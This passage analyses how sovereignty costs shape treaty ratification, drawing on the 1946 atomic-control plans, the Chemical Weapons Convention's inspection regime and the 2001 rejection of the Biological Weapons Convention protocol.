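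Using closely related data, Spilker and Koubi (2016), in *The effects of treaty legality and domestic institutional hurdles on environmental treaty ratification*, reached the more conventional conclusion that countries are less likely to ratify hard treaties. They called a treaty hard if it had at least two of three features: numerical targets, monitoring and enforcement, and dispute settlement. They paired some 160 countries with 220 environmental treaties and tracked each pair yearly from 1950 to 2000, for a total of more than half a million observations. In any given year, the odds that a country would ratify a hard treaty were almost 24 per cent lower than for a soft one.

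This effect is small in absolute terms, about a tenth of a percentage point a year, because ratification in any given year is rare. It is also small compared with the influence of other states. A country's yearly chance of ratifying was about ten percentage points higher for a treaty with the most ratifications than for one that no other country had ratified. Governments may be copying their peers, or they may find a treaty more valuable once others have accepted its restraints.

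The two studies disagree about dispute settlement. It attracted members in the 2013 study, but the 2016 study counts it as part of the hardness that deters them and reports the same negative effect even for treaties with only one of the three features. They also code some treaties differently. For example, the earlier study codes the 1992 UN climate convention as having monitoring, while the later one gives it no credit for monitoring and enforcement. Such judgements can affect the results. Both studies also rely on the same underlying reading of the treaty texts, so they do not independently confirm that strictness deters some states.

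Spilker and Koubi also tested a rival explanation, the difficulty of getting a treaty through a legislature. Requiring legislative approval generally made no difference to ratification, but requiring a supermajority, such as the two-thirds Senate vote in the United States, lowered the odds by about a third. Domestic procedure therefore holds back some countries, though for most it seems to matter less than other factors.

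All of these studies examine only existing agreements, from which negotiators have already removed terms that the most reluctant governments would not accept. Treaties that would have required states to give up too much sovereignty either lost those terms or never reached a vote. The studies therefore probably underestimate the effect of strict treaty design, especially on subjects where governments object strongly and early.

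The existing scores would transfer poorly to security agreements. Spilker and Koubi expect their results to apply to human rights but less to fields where states can punish a violation in kind. A state can respond to a broken arms treaty by building weapons, but it cannot sensibly respond to a neighbour's pollution by polluting more. Hafner-Burton and colleagues' index covers no arms control agreement, and none of its ten questions covers whether outsiders may enter a state's territory. The closest human rights equivalent is a later protocol to the torture convention, which lets independent bodies make regular visits to places of detention. These visits can embarrass a government, but they do not help an enemy plan an attack. A useful score for arms agreements would have to account for who may enter, which sites they may see and how much notice they must give, and then adjust the total for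 what each state has to hide.

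## The 1946 plan for international control of atomic energy

In 1946 the United States, then the only country with an atomic bomb, proposed to hand the mines and plants used to make it to an international body. The proposal is a hard test for the idea of sovereignty costs because it would have changed both who owned a strategic technology and who made the rules for it. Enough documents are now public to compare each government's statements with its actions.

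On 24 January 1946 the United Nations General Assembly created an Atomic Energy Commission of twelve states to propose ways of removing atomic weapons from national arsenals and of protecting states that kept an agreement from states that broke it. The US State Department prepared for the talks by asking five consultants for a plan. Their chairman, David Lilienthal, ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power agency, and their leading physicist was J. Robert Oppenheimer, wartime head of the Los Alamos bomb laboratory. In March *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) set out their recommendation, an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. Historians usually call it the Acheson–Lilienthal report, after Lilienthal and Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state whose committee supervised the work.

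### Why the planners rejected inspection alone

The consultants began with the obvious scheme, a ban on the bomb enforced by inspectors, and unanimously abandoned it. Power stations and bombs require the same ore, plants and materials until a late stage of production. If governments ran the plants, inspectors would therefore have to determine what each government intended to do with the product. A government that feared a rival was secretly cheating would also have a strong reason to start its own secret programme.

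The practical burden of inspection was also severe. A single plant for enriching uranium by gas diffusion would need an estimated 300 inspectors. They would have to question people of every rank, keep track of where scientists worked, and see some industrial secrets. Barnard and colleagues thought Americans would find this as obnoxious as anyone else would. They also doubted that able scientists would take a job that was only policing, and thought that inspectors who did no research of their own would not recognise a new kind of plant.

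The consultants proposed moving the dangerous work out of national control. In Abbott and colleagues' terms, this would have meant far more delegation, so that states could tolerate the inspection that remained.

### What the authority would own, license and inspect

Barnard and colleagues called an activity dangerous if it solved, or could with small changes solve, one of three problems in making a bomb: getting the raw material, producing the explosive material, and building the weapon. The authority would have a monopoly on these activities and license most others.

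| Activity | Who would do it | Form of control |
|---|---|---|
| Mining and refining uranium and thorium | The authority, which would own or lease the deposits | Continuous geological surveys, with access to national territory |
| Making plutonium and separating uranium-235 | The authority, in its own plants | No national plants allowed |
| Research on atomic explosives | The authority | No national research allowed |
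| Research reactors, power reactors using leased fuel | States and private bodies | Licences, design approval and visits by the authority's engineers |
| Medical and scientific use of radioactive tracers | States and private bodies | No limits on safety grounds |

The authority's monopoly would make violations easy to recognise. Under a ban enforced by inspection, whether a uranium mine was lawful would depend on how its ore was used. Under the plan, any mine that the authority did not run would be a violation. Inspectors would only have to find forbidden activity, which is much easier than judging the purpose of permitted activity.

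The division between national and international work had a technical weakness. States were to receive "denatured" fuel, which the authority would mix with other material to make it unsuitable for bombs. The consultants admitted that a capable state could reverse the process with considerable effort. They estimated that a state might need two or three years to make a few weapons from fuel diverted from one power reactor.

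For suspicious sites outside the licensing system, the consultants suggested that the authority take its evidence to a body such as the International Court, which could then ask the state concerned to grant access. They thought this would intrude on national sovereignty little enough to be practical. They did not discuss sovereignty to a comparable extent when proposing a larger transfer, the authority's ownership of every uranium mine and bomb-material plant in the world. They expected the jobs and peaceful benefits of atomic energy to make that ownership acceptable.

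The Acheson–Lilienthal Report planned for the collapse of its proposed international authority. The authority would have at most a token guard, so it could not stop a host country from seizing its plants. The report therefore relied on a balance of power between states as the last line of defence. Plants and stockpiles would be spread among countries so that if one government seized those on its own soil, its rivals could do the same.

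### The order of the stages

The plan moved knowledge and physical control to the authority in steps. The covering letter from Acheson's committee and the report itself together give this order:

1. **Negotiation.** The United States would disclose enough theory for other governments to judge the plan. Acheson's committee estimated that this might save up to a year for a well-equipped country that could otherwise build a bomb in five.
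2. **Raw materials.** Once states had ratified a charter, the authority would receive most of the remaining scientific knowledge and start to survey and take control of uranium and thorium.
3. **Production.** The authority would receive industrial know-how and take charge of the plants that made bomb material.
4. **Explosives.** Only at the end would it learn how to construct a bomb.

Barnard and colleagues insisted only that control of raw materials come first. They left the rest of the timetable to negotiation, and Acheson's committee stressed that the plan set no date for the United States to stop making bombs.

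### Baruch's penalties and the veto

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier popular with conservatives in Congress, to present the plan. Baruch's speech to the UN commission on 14 June, reprinted by Atomic Archive as *The Baruch Plan* (1946), kept the authority and its monopoly on dangerous work. It was vaguer about raw materials, which the authority would hold under its "dominion" in ways that depended on local geology and economics. The American government had already started to reduce the powers it would delegate. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, a study of the episode for lessons about newer technologies such as AI, conclude that Baruch shifted mining and refining towards private industry.

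Baruch's main addition was to propose fixed penalties for possessing a bomb or bomb material, seizing the authority's property, obstructing its work, or running a dangerous project without its licence. Under the UN Charter, the Security Council could impose sanctions only if all five permanent members (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) agreed, so each could block its own punishment. Baruch proposed that no veto should protect a state that broke the atomic agreement, and said he was concerned with the veto only on this subject.

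Baruch defended the change by arguing that a violation could leave too little time for a debate that one member could prolong or defeat. A country starting from nothing might need several years to build a bomb, but once the authority had plants in many countries, a government that seized one might have a bomb within twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret.

Zaidi and Dafoe cite several Americans who thought the veto hardly mattered, among them Acheson, the columnist Walter Lippmann and Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce. Wallace argued that if a state broke the treaty, the others would be free to respond as they saw fit, up to declaring war, whatever the Security Council did. This is a strong objection, because punishing a great power would have risked war with or without a veto. The veto gave a permanent member legal protection and some diplomatic delay, but not physical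 protection.

### The Soviet counter-proposal

The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied five days later, on 19 June. His *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* (1946) proposed a treaty banning atomic weapons. Members would promise not to make, keep or use them, and would destroy existing stocks within three months of the treaty's entry into force. Each state would punish violations under its own law. *Australian Delegation, United Nations, to Department of External Affairs* (1946), a cable sent from New York that evening, reported that Gromyko had also proposed two committees, one to arrange the exchange of scientific information and the other to study ways of preventing misuse, including policing and sanctions. Control would thus come at some point after the ban.

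The two texts would have had opposite effects on the two countries. The Soviet ban required no outside authority, but it would have disarmed the United States within months, while the Soviet Union had no atomic weapons to give up. It also provided no way to detect a secret Soviet programme.

In July the Otago Daily Times (1946) reported Gromyko's argument against the American plan, that sovereignty was a cornerstone of the United Nations and that touching it would threaten the whole organisation. He gave a fuller account of his objections on 14 February 1947 (UN Security Council, *Hundred and Sixth Meeting*, 1947). He complained that the American proposals were meant to secure an atomic monopoly for one country and put off the ban indefinitely, and that the United States was meanwhile continuing to produce bombs to put pressure on other governments. He also objected that the authority would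 have the right to own and manage plants, and that removing the veto violated the UN Charter.

Yet he accepted that inspectors could decide some matters by majority vote under their own rules, a position the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, had already taken in the General Assembly.

### The vote of 30 December 1946

The UN commission voted on its report on the afternoon of 30 December. Ten states voted in favour and none against, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, Kihss (1946) reported in the New York Herald Tribune. The ten were the United States, Britain, France, China, Australia, Brazil, Canada, Egypt, Mexico and the Netherlands. Some later accounts get the details wrong. OSTI's *International Control*, a US Energy Department history, dates the vote to 31 December, and Zaidi and Dafoe place it in the Security Council. The Security Council's record shows that the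 commission's chairman sent the report to the council on 31 December, and in the same record Gromyko refers to his speech at the commission's meeting the day before.

The states had approved a report to the Security Council that contained Baruch's principles and the clause against the veto, but no government had signed a treaty. The Soviet Union could veto any substantive decision by the council, and in March 1947 the council asked the commission for a second report. Kihss described the veto over punishments as the only major point of disagreement. That looked too hopeful six weeks later, when Gromyko again raised ownership of the plants and the timing of the ban.

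In a body of twelve, the Soviet Union could rely on only one other delegation to stay out of the majority. The United States could therefore give up its veto over punishments for atomic violations with some confidence that it would not lose the votes that followed, but the Soviet Union could not.

### What the United States would have given up, and when

If the plan had taken full effect, the United States would have surrendered more than any other country. No state would have owned atomic weapons, bomb material or the plants to produce it. The plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford would have passed to the international authority, which would have built similar ones abroad, and the United States would have lost its lead in knowledge.

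Almost all of this would have come at the end of the timetable. Baruch said that the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only after an adequate control system, including punishments, was operating effectively. The whole commitment also depended on American constitutional processes, which for a treaty meant Senate approval. Barnard and colleagues pointed out that if the plan broke down partway through, the United States would still have its facilities and would be in a favourable position. They also expected the American monopoly to end within five to twenty years under any policy, so the United States was offering to give up an asset that was losing value.

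The Soviet Union would have had to make sacrifices earlier than the United States, because its secrecy about uranium deposits and technical progress would have been at stake in the first operating stage. Wallace compared these two secrets to the only cards in the Soviet hand and complained that Washington wanted to see both before deciding whether to go on playing. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the Baruch Plan gave the United States a hidden veto, because it could learn the Soviet position and then leave. That slightly overstates the difference, since the survey covered the whole world's supplies and Barnard and colleagues expected every member to share what it knew. The inequality was that the United States would still have had bombs after the survey.

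A hypothetical example shows how much the order of the plan's stages could matter. Suppose that giving up its arsenal would cost the United States 100 units, but that it sees only a one-in-five chance of the plan lasting until that stage. Its expected cost is 0.2 × 100 = 20. If opening its territory at the start would certainly cost the Soviet Union 30, the Soviet expected cost is higher, even though disarming would cost the United States more than three times as much.

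### Authority, power and the Soviet bomb

Two of Gromyko's objections clearly concern authority. The international body would have owned industrial plants inside the Soviet Union, and other states could have ordered punishment without Soviet consent. Both objections match the prediction that a state resists delegation more than the substance of a rule. His willingness to let inspectors decide by majority seems to count against the prediction, but the concession was limited because the Soviet Union would still have had a veto over the response to any violation they reported.

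The origins of that concession also reduce its value as evidence. The historian David Holloway traces them in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, using cables from Stalin's papers. In October 1946 Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, a scientific adviser to the Soviet delegation, warned that Moscow appeared to oppose all verification. On 7 November Molotov told Stalin that the Americans were attacking Soviet proposals for not addressing control, and suggested adding permanent international control with special inspection bodies. Stalin approved two days later. Because the change was a response to public criticism, it is weak evidence of how many inspectors he would have admitted.

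Gromyko's complaints about the American monopoly and the delayed ban concern unequal power. They would have lost most of their force if the United States had destroyed its bombs first, even with the same authority in charge. Foreign access is harder to classify, because it both reduces a government's authority over its territory and exposes its secrets to a rival. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that any monitoring could have given the United States enough information without seeming to the Soviet Union to threaten its existence. In this case, the rivalry determined how large the sovereignty cost was.

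The Soviet Union also wanted the bomb itself, so it had reason to refuse an effective ban even if no foreigner had ever managed a Soviet plant. This weakens any explanation based on authority alone. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke, and the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. A government that objected only to foreign control might have chosen on its own not to build the bomb, as the Reagan administration later chose to observe the limits in an arms treaty it would not ratify.

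American behaviour points in a similar direction. Washington rejected the Soviet convention, which would have delegated no authority, and proposed a plan that delegated a great deal. It was apparently willing to bear a high sovereignty cost, at least on paper and at a later date, in return for a reliable check on other states. OSTI's history attributes the refusal of a ban without such a check to fear of Soviet troops in Europe while American forces were demobilising. Washington refused because of defence and verification, and concern about ceding authority played little part.

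### Whether either side meant to agree

Historians disagree about how serious the American offer was. Drawing on work by Barton Bernstein and Gregg Herken, Zaidi and Dafoe find every sign that the people who wrote the March report believed it could work. But they write that by the middle of 1946 the government that adopted it had lost whatever hope it had and was negotiating for propaganda. Shane Maddock, whose 2010 book they cite, argues that Baruch designed his version as an obvious propaganda ploy. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest other motives for his changes, including a wish to protect the United States if the plan failed, sympathy for private business, and pride, as he had refused to be a mere "messenger boy" for someone else's report.

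These readings are partly compatible, because the people who draft a plan and the officials who use it can want different things. Baruch may have held firm on the veto because he expected refusal, or because he thought a treaty without certain punishment was worthless. The evidence does not settle his intentions, but it shows that he chose to take a public stand on a point that well-placed colleagues considered unimportant. Zaidi and Dafoe think his rhetoric then left him little room to compromise.

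Moscow's motives are less disputed. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko hold that the Soviet Union did not expect anyone to accept its convention and proposed it for propaganda, and perhaps also to learn about the American programme. Holloway is a little more cautious. He finds that Stalin and Molotov followed the talks closely, but warns that this does not mean they thought agreement possible or desirable. He also quotes Gromyko's judgement, some forty years later, that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb and understood that Truman would not give up his. Such a late recollection is weak evidence of Stalin's private thinking, though the Soviet crash programme to build a bomb supports it.

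Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that several causes were each probably enough to produce it. If they are right, the outcome cannot show how much the question of authority mattered by itself. Later Soviet proposals give a better indication. In January 1952, more than two years after the American monopoly ended, the Soviet Union proposed that a ban and strict international control take effect at the same time. It had dropped its demand that the ban come first, but it still insisted that the control body not interfere in states' domestic affairs.

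## Inspections for chemical and biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention and the Chemical Weapons Convention ban similar weapons but differ sharply on inspection. The biological treaty, opened for signature in 1972, bars states from developing, producing or stockpiling germs and toxins as weapons, but no international body checks that they obey. The chemical treaty, opened for signature in 1993, created a permanent inspectorate with the right to enter military and industrial sites.

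Between 1995 and 2001, governments tried to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States ended the attempt four years after accepting chemical weapons inspections on its own soil. These two decisions are a better test of sovereignty costs than the 1946 atomic plan, because the same government gave opposite answers to similar requests within a short time.

### Why inspections can endanger the inspected state

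Foreign inspectors reduce a government's authority over its territory and may also expose its secrets to a rival. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) bases its theory on exposure alone. An arms agreement could leave rivals equally strong for less money than an arms race. The paper argues that they rarely make one because inspectors learn more than whether a state complies. Someone who confirms that a base holds no banned missiles may also learn how to attack the base. Fear of secret cheating does not fully explain why agreements are rare, because a state can prove its compliance by allowing inspections.

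In their model, state A worries that state B will arm. In each period, A either offers B a settlement of their dispute or takes a costly step such as war, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own. B decides whether to admit inspectors and whether to arm in secret. B will keep a promise not to arm if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here τ is the chance that A detects a secret effort in a given period, and λ is the chance that the effort succeeds in that period. G is how much better off B would be with the weapon than under the punishment for cheating, and k is the cost of the effort. S is the value the two sides save by avoiding conflict, and δ is the weight they give to the next period relative to the present one. The left-hand side is the reward B would lose, multiplied by the chance that A finds out, either by detecting the effort or by seeing the finished weapon. The right-hand side is B's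 expected gain from cheating.

Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency requirement. They add a security requirement that inspections must not reveal so much to A that it would rather attack B than keep the agreement.

An invented example shows how the two requirements interact. Let δ be 0.9, which makes everything in dispute worth 10 over time. A conflict today would give A 5 and B 3 and waste the remaining 2, so S is 2. With the new weapon, B would get 8 from a conflict instead of 3, so G is 5. Secret arming costs B 0.1 per period.

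| | Slow to arm | Quick to arm |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that secret arming succeeds in one period (λ) | 20% | 30% |
| Lowest chance of detection that deters B, if inspectors learn no other secrets | 31% | 56% |
| Most that A could expect from a conflict after inspections without wrecking the deal (5 without inspections) | 6.1 | 5.6 |

If B can arm quickly, A needs to watch it more closely, but B can afford to reveal less.

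In the model, B does not object to foreign authority in itself. If inspectors could learn nothing militarily useful, the two sides would always find an acceptable agreement, however strong the temptation to cheat. This would mean that much of what governments call a loss of sovereignty in arms control is a fear of exposing military information.

Inspection by an international body raises the sovereignty cost, because the inspected state hands over some control. But it may reveal less to rivals, because the body can tell them whether the state complies and nothing else. Coe and Vaynman warn that this works only if both sides trust the body to be impartial and to keep spies out.

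Coe and Vaynman's clearest case is Iraq, which had suspended its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes by 1996 but continued to obstruct inspectors. In 2003 the United States invaded, largely to end programmes that were no longer running. Drawing on work by Gregory Koblentz, Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam Hussein obstructed inspectors because he feared being overthrown, whereas the usual explanation is that he wanted Iran to think he still had the weapons. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and had reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Almost all the visits Iraq obstructed involved sites such as Saddam's palaces or the Special Security Office, which both concealed weapons programmes and protected him.

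A state may also want to hide its weaknesses. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships by treaty without inspections, since spies could easily see such large ships being built over several years. Limits on armies and aircraft would have required inspectors, because states could quickly turn conscripts and civil aircraft factories to military use. Britain opposed such inspections. In 1932 its Admiralty warned that inspectors might find some stocks of war material dangerously low, and ministers feared that France would then doubt Britain's promise to defend it.

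The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles shows how negotiators can reduce the problem. The United States first proposed inspecting Soviet missile sites at any time and place, then concluded that it could not accept the same inspections at home. It later proposed access to only one production facility, with a sensor that would show whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. The Soviet leadership came to think that inspections would embarrass its generals more than they would weaken the country.

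These cases show that governments worried about exposure, and they often said so in internal papers, where they had little reason to invent excuses. The cases do not show how often that worry was decisive. The three rivalries account for almost 40 per cent of all arming in the past two centuries, but that figure does not show how much of the spending a safer form of inspection would have prevented. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, points out that we must first ask what leads adversaries to negotiate at all. Washington was trying to overthrow the Iraqi government and might have rejected any agreement that kept it in power.

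### How the chemical convention checks its members

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect on 29 April 1997. It bans chemical weapons and requires members to destroy any they have. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), an international body in The Hague, monitors compliance.

Members declare their weapons and the industrial plants that work with chemicals on the convention's three schedules. The first schedule covers toxic chemicals with little or no peaceful use. WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025) describes regular inspections of declared military and industrial sites to check the declarations. The OPCW also has a network of laboratories that analyse samples off-site and must keep passing proficiency tests. Host governments send escorts with the inspectors. India's National Authority CWC, the office responsible for the convention, instructs its escorts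 to protect the inspected company's confidential information.

Routine inspections cover only what a state has declared. For anything else, a member can request a challenge inspection of any site on another member's territory. Gade (2013), a former chief inspector at the OPCW, considers this the most significant part of the Chemical Weapons Convention. A member with suspicions may also ask the other government for an explanation. The OPCW's Executive Council, which has 41 member states, has twelve hours to stop a requested inspection, and can do so only by a three-quarters majority of all its members. Otherwise the inspection goes ahead, and the accused state must permit it (US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, *CWC Treaty Article IX*).

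Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, no member government can veto an inspection of its own territory. In 1946 Baruch wanted to remove the veto over punishment, but the convention removes it only from fact-finding. The OPCW can refer a serious violation to the Security Council, where the permanent members still have their vetoes. This arrangement is close to the position Gromyko took in 1947.

Under the convention's managed access rules, the inspected state must let the team into the requested site to establish facts relevant to the suspicion, but it may shield sensitive equipment and information unrelated to chemical weapons. It may remove papers from offices, cover equipment, log off computers, or limit sample analysis to checking for listed chemicals. It can also let inspectors choose a few rooms at random instead of opening all of them. A state that restricts access must make every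 reasonable effort to prove its compliance by other means. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, managed access is meant to keep the chance of detection high while reducing what else inspectors can learn.

No state requested a challenge inspection in the first twenty-five years of the Chemical Weapons Convention. The United States has accused Russia of violating the convention but has not asked for one. A government that makes a request may have to reveal how it got its information, and if inspectors find nothing, the accused state can present the result as proof of innocence. Cole found that members of the human rights covenant had likewise never used their right to file complaints against each other. Challenge inspections may still deter cheating, but governments accept a sovereignty cost more easily when it is not imposed in practice.

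### The terms on which the United States joined

The US Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention on 24 April 1997 by 74 votes to 26. During the debate, a senator quoted in the Congressional Record described earlier nuclear inspections as "an unheard of compromise of traditional sovereignty" and praised the convention for extending them. The Arms Control Association's *Summary of the Senate Resolution of Ratification* records that supporters and opponents agreed on 28 conditions and dropped five others that would have prevented ratification.

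Many of the 28 conditions set out by the U.S. Senate (1997) concern money or reports to Congress. Others limit what the OPCW can do in the United States or make demands of other members.

| Subject | Condition |
|---|---|
| Samples | No sample collected in the United States may go to a laboratory abroad |
| Searches | If a site's owner refuses entry, the government must get a criminal search warrant for a challenge inspection or an administrative warrant for a routine one |
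| Business secrets | If an OPCW official leaks an American company's secrets and causes it losses, the United States withholds half its annual contribution unless the OPCW lifts the official's immunity or the company is satisfied |
| Export controls | The president must certify that the convention does not require the United States to weaken its controls |
| Suspected violators | If the president finds persuasive evidence of a violation that threatens US security, he must urgently seek a challenge inspection |

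The senators wanted strict inspections abroad but tight limits on inspections at home. Even the duty to seek a challenge inspection has an exception for requests that would endanger intelligence sources.

Congress went further in the October 1998 law that put the convention into effect. Under the U.S. Code's *National security exception* (2019), the president may refuse an inspection of any facility in the United States if he determines that it may threaten national security. This conflicts with the convention, which allows a state to shield secrets during a challenge inspection but not to turn the inspectors away. Under the U.S. Code, the 1998 law still prohibits private persons from obstructing an authorised inspection.

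The Senate's conditions and the 1998 law are good evidence of sovereignty costs, because they leave the ban intact but reduce the powers of outsiders. A government would act this way if it wanted other states restrained but disliked foreign control. The restrictions also make the treaty less useful. If every member kept its samples at home and let its leader refuse inspectors, a challenge inspection would catch very few violators. The Senate declared that the convention served American interests only if all members strictly complied, but it weakened one way of checking whether they did.

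The ban itself added little to what the United States had decided to do. American law already required the country to destroy its chemical weapons stockpile by the end of 2004, and the convention extended the deadline to April 2007. Other members would also have to destroy their stockpiles.

### A biological ban without inspectors

The United States unilaterally renounced biological weapons in 1969. The Biological Weapons Convention later bound all its members to do the same but did not create an inspectorate. Chayes (2021), in *Arms Control and Verification*, traces the lack of verification to the Cold War, when remote sensing could not reveal whether a laboratory was making weapons and the two blocs could not agree on inspections on the ground. The Soviet Union had also resisted an American demand for seven on-site inspections under a proposed ban on all nuclear tests.

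A member of the Biological Weapons Convention that suspects a violation can complain to the Security Council, where any permanent member can block action. The Soviet Union joined the convention and then ran a large secret weapons programme, which Russia acknowledged in 1992. The convention had a very low sovereignty cost and gave members correspondingly little assurance that others were complying.

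In 1995 the members began negotiating a binding addition to the convention, called a protocol, to strengthen confidence in compliance. After six years they had a 343-page draft with many disputed passages in brackets. In March 2001, the chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, offered a shorter compromise text. It provided for declarations, visits to some of the declared sites, investigations and a new international organisation to run the system.

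The new Bush administration made no official comment on the text for months while reviewing it, as Brugger reported at the time in *U.S. BWC Protocol Policy Still Unclear With Talks Short on Time*. Pearson, Dando and Sims, in *Compounding the Error in Rejecting the Composite Protocol*, count more than 50 of the roughly 55 negotiating states as backing Tóth's text as the basis for a final decision.

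### The American rejection of July 2001

On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the other delegations that the United States could not support the draft biological weapons protocol, even with changes. Only some of the reasons he gave in the *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001) concern sovereignty costs.

Mahley argued that the biological weapons protocol would not catch cheats. The ingredients of chemical weapons are toxic and corrosive, and only a limited number of plants can make them economically. These plants are easy to recognise, so failing to declare one is itself suspicious. American planners relied on the same principle in 1946 when they proposed that any uranium mine outside international control should count as a violation. By contrast, almost any sizeable biological facility could switch to weapons work. Mahley estimated that the United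 States alone had thousands or tens of thousands of relevant sites, and said that they changed often.

The protocol would have required states to declare only some of these sites, and inspectors would have regularly visited only a sample of those. Because most of the world's biological industry is in countries unlikely to build such weapons, most visits would have taken place there. Mahley added that even the most intrusive inspections physically possible would not produce useful, accurate or complete information.

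He next argued that the United States had the most secrets at risk because its biodefence programme was the most extensive that any participant had described. He said that limited declarations would let a cheat hide its work in undeclared sites, but that declarations wide enough to prevent this would make the risk to national security information "truly unbearable". Coe and Vaynman describe this trade-off, though their cases include neither the chemical nor the biological weapons convention.

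Mahley also worried about companies' secrets. A factory's capacity reveals the size of its market, and its layout may reveal why it is efficient. He did not think managed access would solve the problem, because a company that hid its equipment might look guilty. A rival government or competitor could also make a false accusation that the company could refute only by disclosing more.

Some delegations wanted existing export-control arrangements to end once the protocol took effect, but the United States refused because it considered them useful against proliferation. Mahley also said that parts of the text did not meet the requirements for Senate ratification.

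Supporters of the protocol had argued the opposite before Mahley spoke. The Arms Control Association had warned that rejecting it would be a serious mistake. It argued that the protocol's confidentiality rules would place no undue burden on the United States and that the text was generous on every point Washington had called critical. According to the published record of Mahley's testimony, *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2001), James Leonard, who had led the American delegation in the talks on the original convention, had told a House subcommittee earlier in July that the protocol would improve American security despite its flaws.

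Mahley's argument about detection is strong against anyone who expected the protocol to prove that states were complying, but weaker against those who expected only that declarations and the chance of a visit would make cheating riskier. His claim that inspectors would learn much about companies and almost nothing about weapons could be true. A fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or biological agents, according to War on the Rocks, so an inspector might understand a company's production methods without being able to tell what the company planned to make next.

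Some observers thought the talks would have stalled even without the American decision, because several states were refusing to agree until others accepted demands that would have weakened the convention.

### Talks since the rejection

For two decades after 2001, members mostly exchanged information and discussed voluntary measures. In December 2022 they set up a working group to discuss ways to strengthen the convention, including compliance and verification. President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2025 that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system.

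*UNIDIR advances dialogue on science and technology for the Biological Weapons Convention* (Lopez Conte, 2026) summarises discussions that the UN Institute for Disarmament Research held in 2026 on scientific advice and practical tools for the convention. *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum* (Khotcholava, 2026) argues that new measures must cover threats to agriculture and equipment as well as AI-enabled risks. The convention still had no inspectorate when the working group met again in Geneva on 7 December 2026. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, urged the group to step up controls and warned that AI could greatly increase the danger, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat*.

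### What differed between the treaties

| | Chemical convention, 1997 | Biological protocol, 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Powers of inspectors | Routine inspections of declared sites, challenge inspections anywhere | Visits to a sample of declared sites, investigations of suspected violations |
| Main gain for the United States | Other members must destroy their weapons under inspection | Some added deterrence, but no new ban |
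| Sites to watch | Fairly few, with recognisable equipment | Thousands, changing often |
| American defence secrets at risk | Relatively few, since the stockpile was due for destruction | Many, in the largest biodefence programme |
| American industry | Main chemical trade association in favour | Drug companies against routine visits |

If a sovereignty cost means only authority given up, it wrongly predicts which agreement the United States would join. The United States joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and rejected the biological weapons protocol, even though the convention gave outsiders at least as much power as the protocol would have. The chemical inspectorate already had a right to demand entry to undeclared sites, and no single government could stop it. A measure based on the agreements' design would probably assign the convention the higher sovereignty cost.

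Sovereignty costs explain more if they include what inspections expose. Armed forces kept chemical weapons in a few specialised units, so inspectors who saw them learned little about other military capabilities. American biodefence work was an active programme that the government wanted to keep and protect, and inspections could show an enemy which diseases the country was and was not prepared for. The sovereignty cost of inspection was therefore probably higher in 2001, even though the inspectors' formal powers were no greater.

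The difference in detection was probably more important, but it can't explain everything either. In 1997 the Senate noted that American intelligence agencies had little confidence in their ability to monitor the chemical convention, but approved it anyway. Poor detection was tolerable because the convention also obliged other states to destroy their weapons. Biological weapons were already banned, so the protocol mainly offered better checking. If the checks did not work, the United States would have gained very little in return for even a small burden.

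Industry's position is harder to treat as a separate cause. American chemical companies had helped shape the Chemical Weapons Convention's inspection rules and had a commercial reason to want ratification, because the convention restricts trade in some chemicals with countries outside it. Drug companies had no comparable incentive to support the biological weapons protocol, and a single production method could be worth far more to them than a plant's output of bulk chemicals was to a chemical company. Their opposition reflected the same high exposure and low benefit that concerned the government, although it also made the protocol harder to defend at home.

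The change of government in 2001 may have affected how the United States refused. The Clinton administration had stayed in the talks for six years, while the Bush administration ended them within months of receiving the compromise text. Mahley said that the American objections dated from 1995. This claim supports his case, but it is plausible given how many protections the United States had already negotiated. The president's party cannot be the whole explanation, since a Republican-majority Senate had approved the chemical convention.

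Reducing the protocol's sovereignty costs also reduced its benefits. Mahley acknowledged that the compromise text contained protections for biodefence that the United States had demanded. Each exemption made the protocol safer for American laboratories but also made cheating easier to hide, so part of the weakness he criticised came from his own government's demands. If he was right that even unlimited inspections would have failed, biology itself ruled out a useful agreement and sovereignty costs hardly mattered. But if he exaggerated, they mattered a good deal, because the effort to reduce them removed the provisions that might have made the protocol work.

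He may have exaggerated, since the other governments supported the protocol. They faced the same difficulty of detection, and several European supporters had large drug industries. But none had a biodefence programme as extensive as the American one, and few were as likely to be falsely accused. The same text posed a greater risk to the United States than to its allies, as one would expect from Bradley and Kelley's account.

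## The pandemic agreement and the health regulations

Arms agreements make it hard to tell what governments are objecting to, because inspections both reduce a state's authority and expose its secrets. Agreements on infectious disease involve few military secrets, so objections to them should mostly concern authority. If sovereignty costs are highest in national security, as Abbott and Snidal argued, these objections should be milder than objections to arms agreements. If governments respond to what a text requires, their objections should fade when negotiators remove the demanding provisions.

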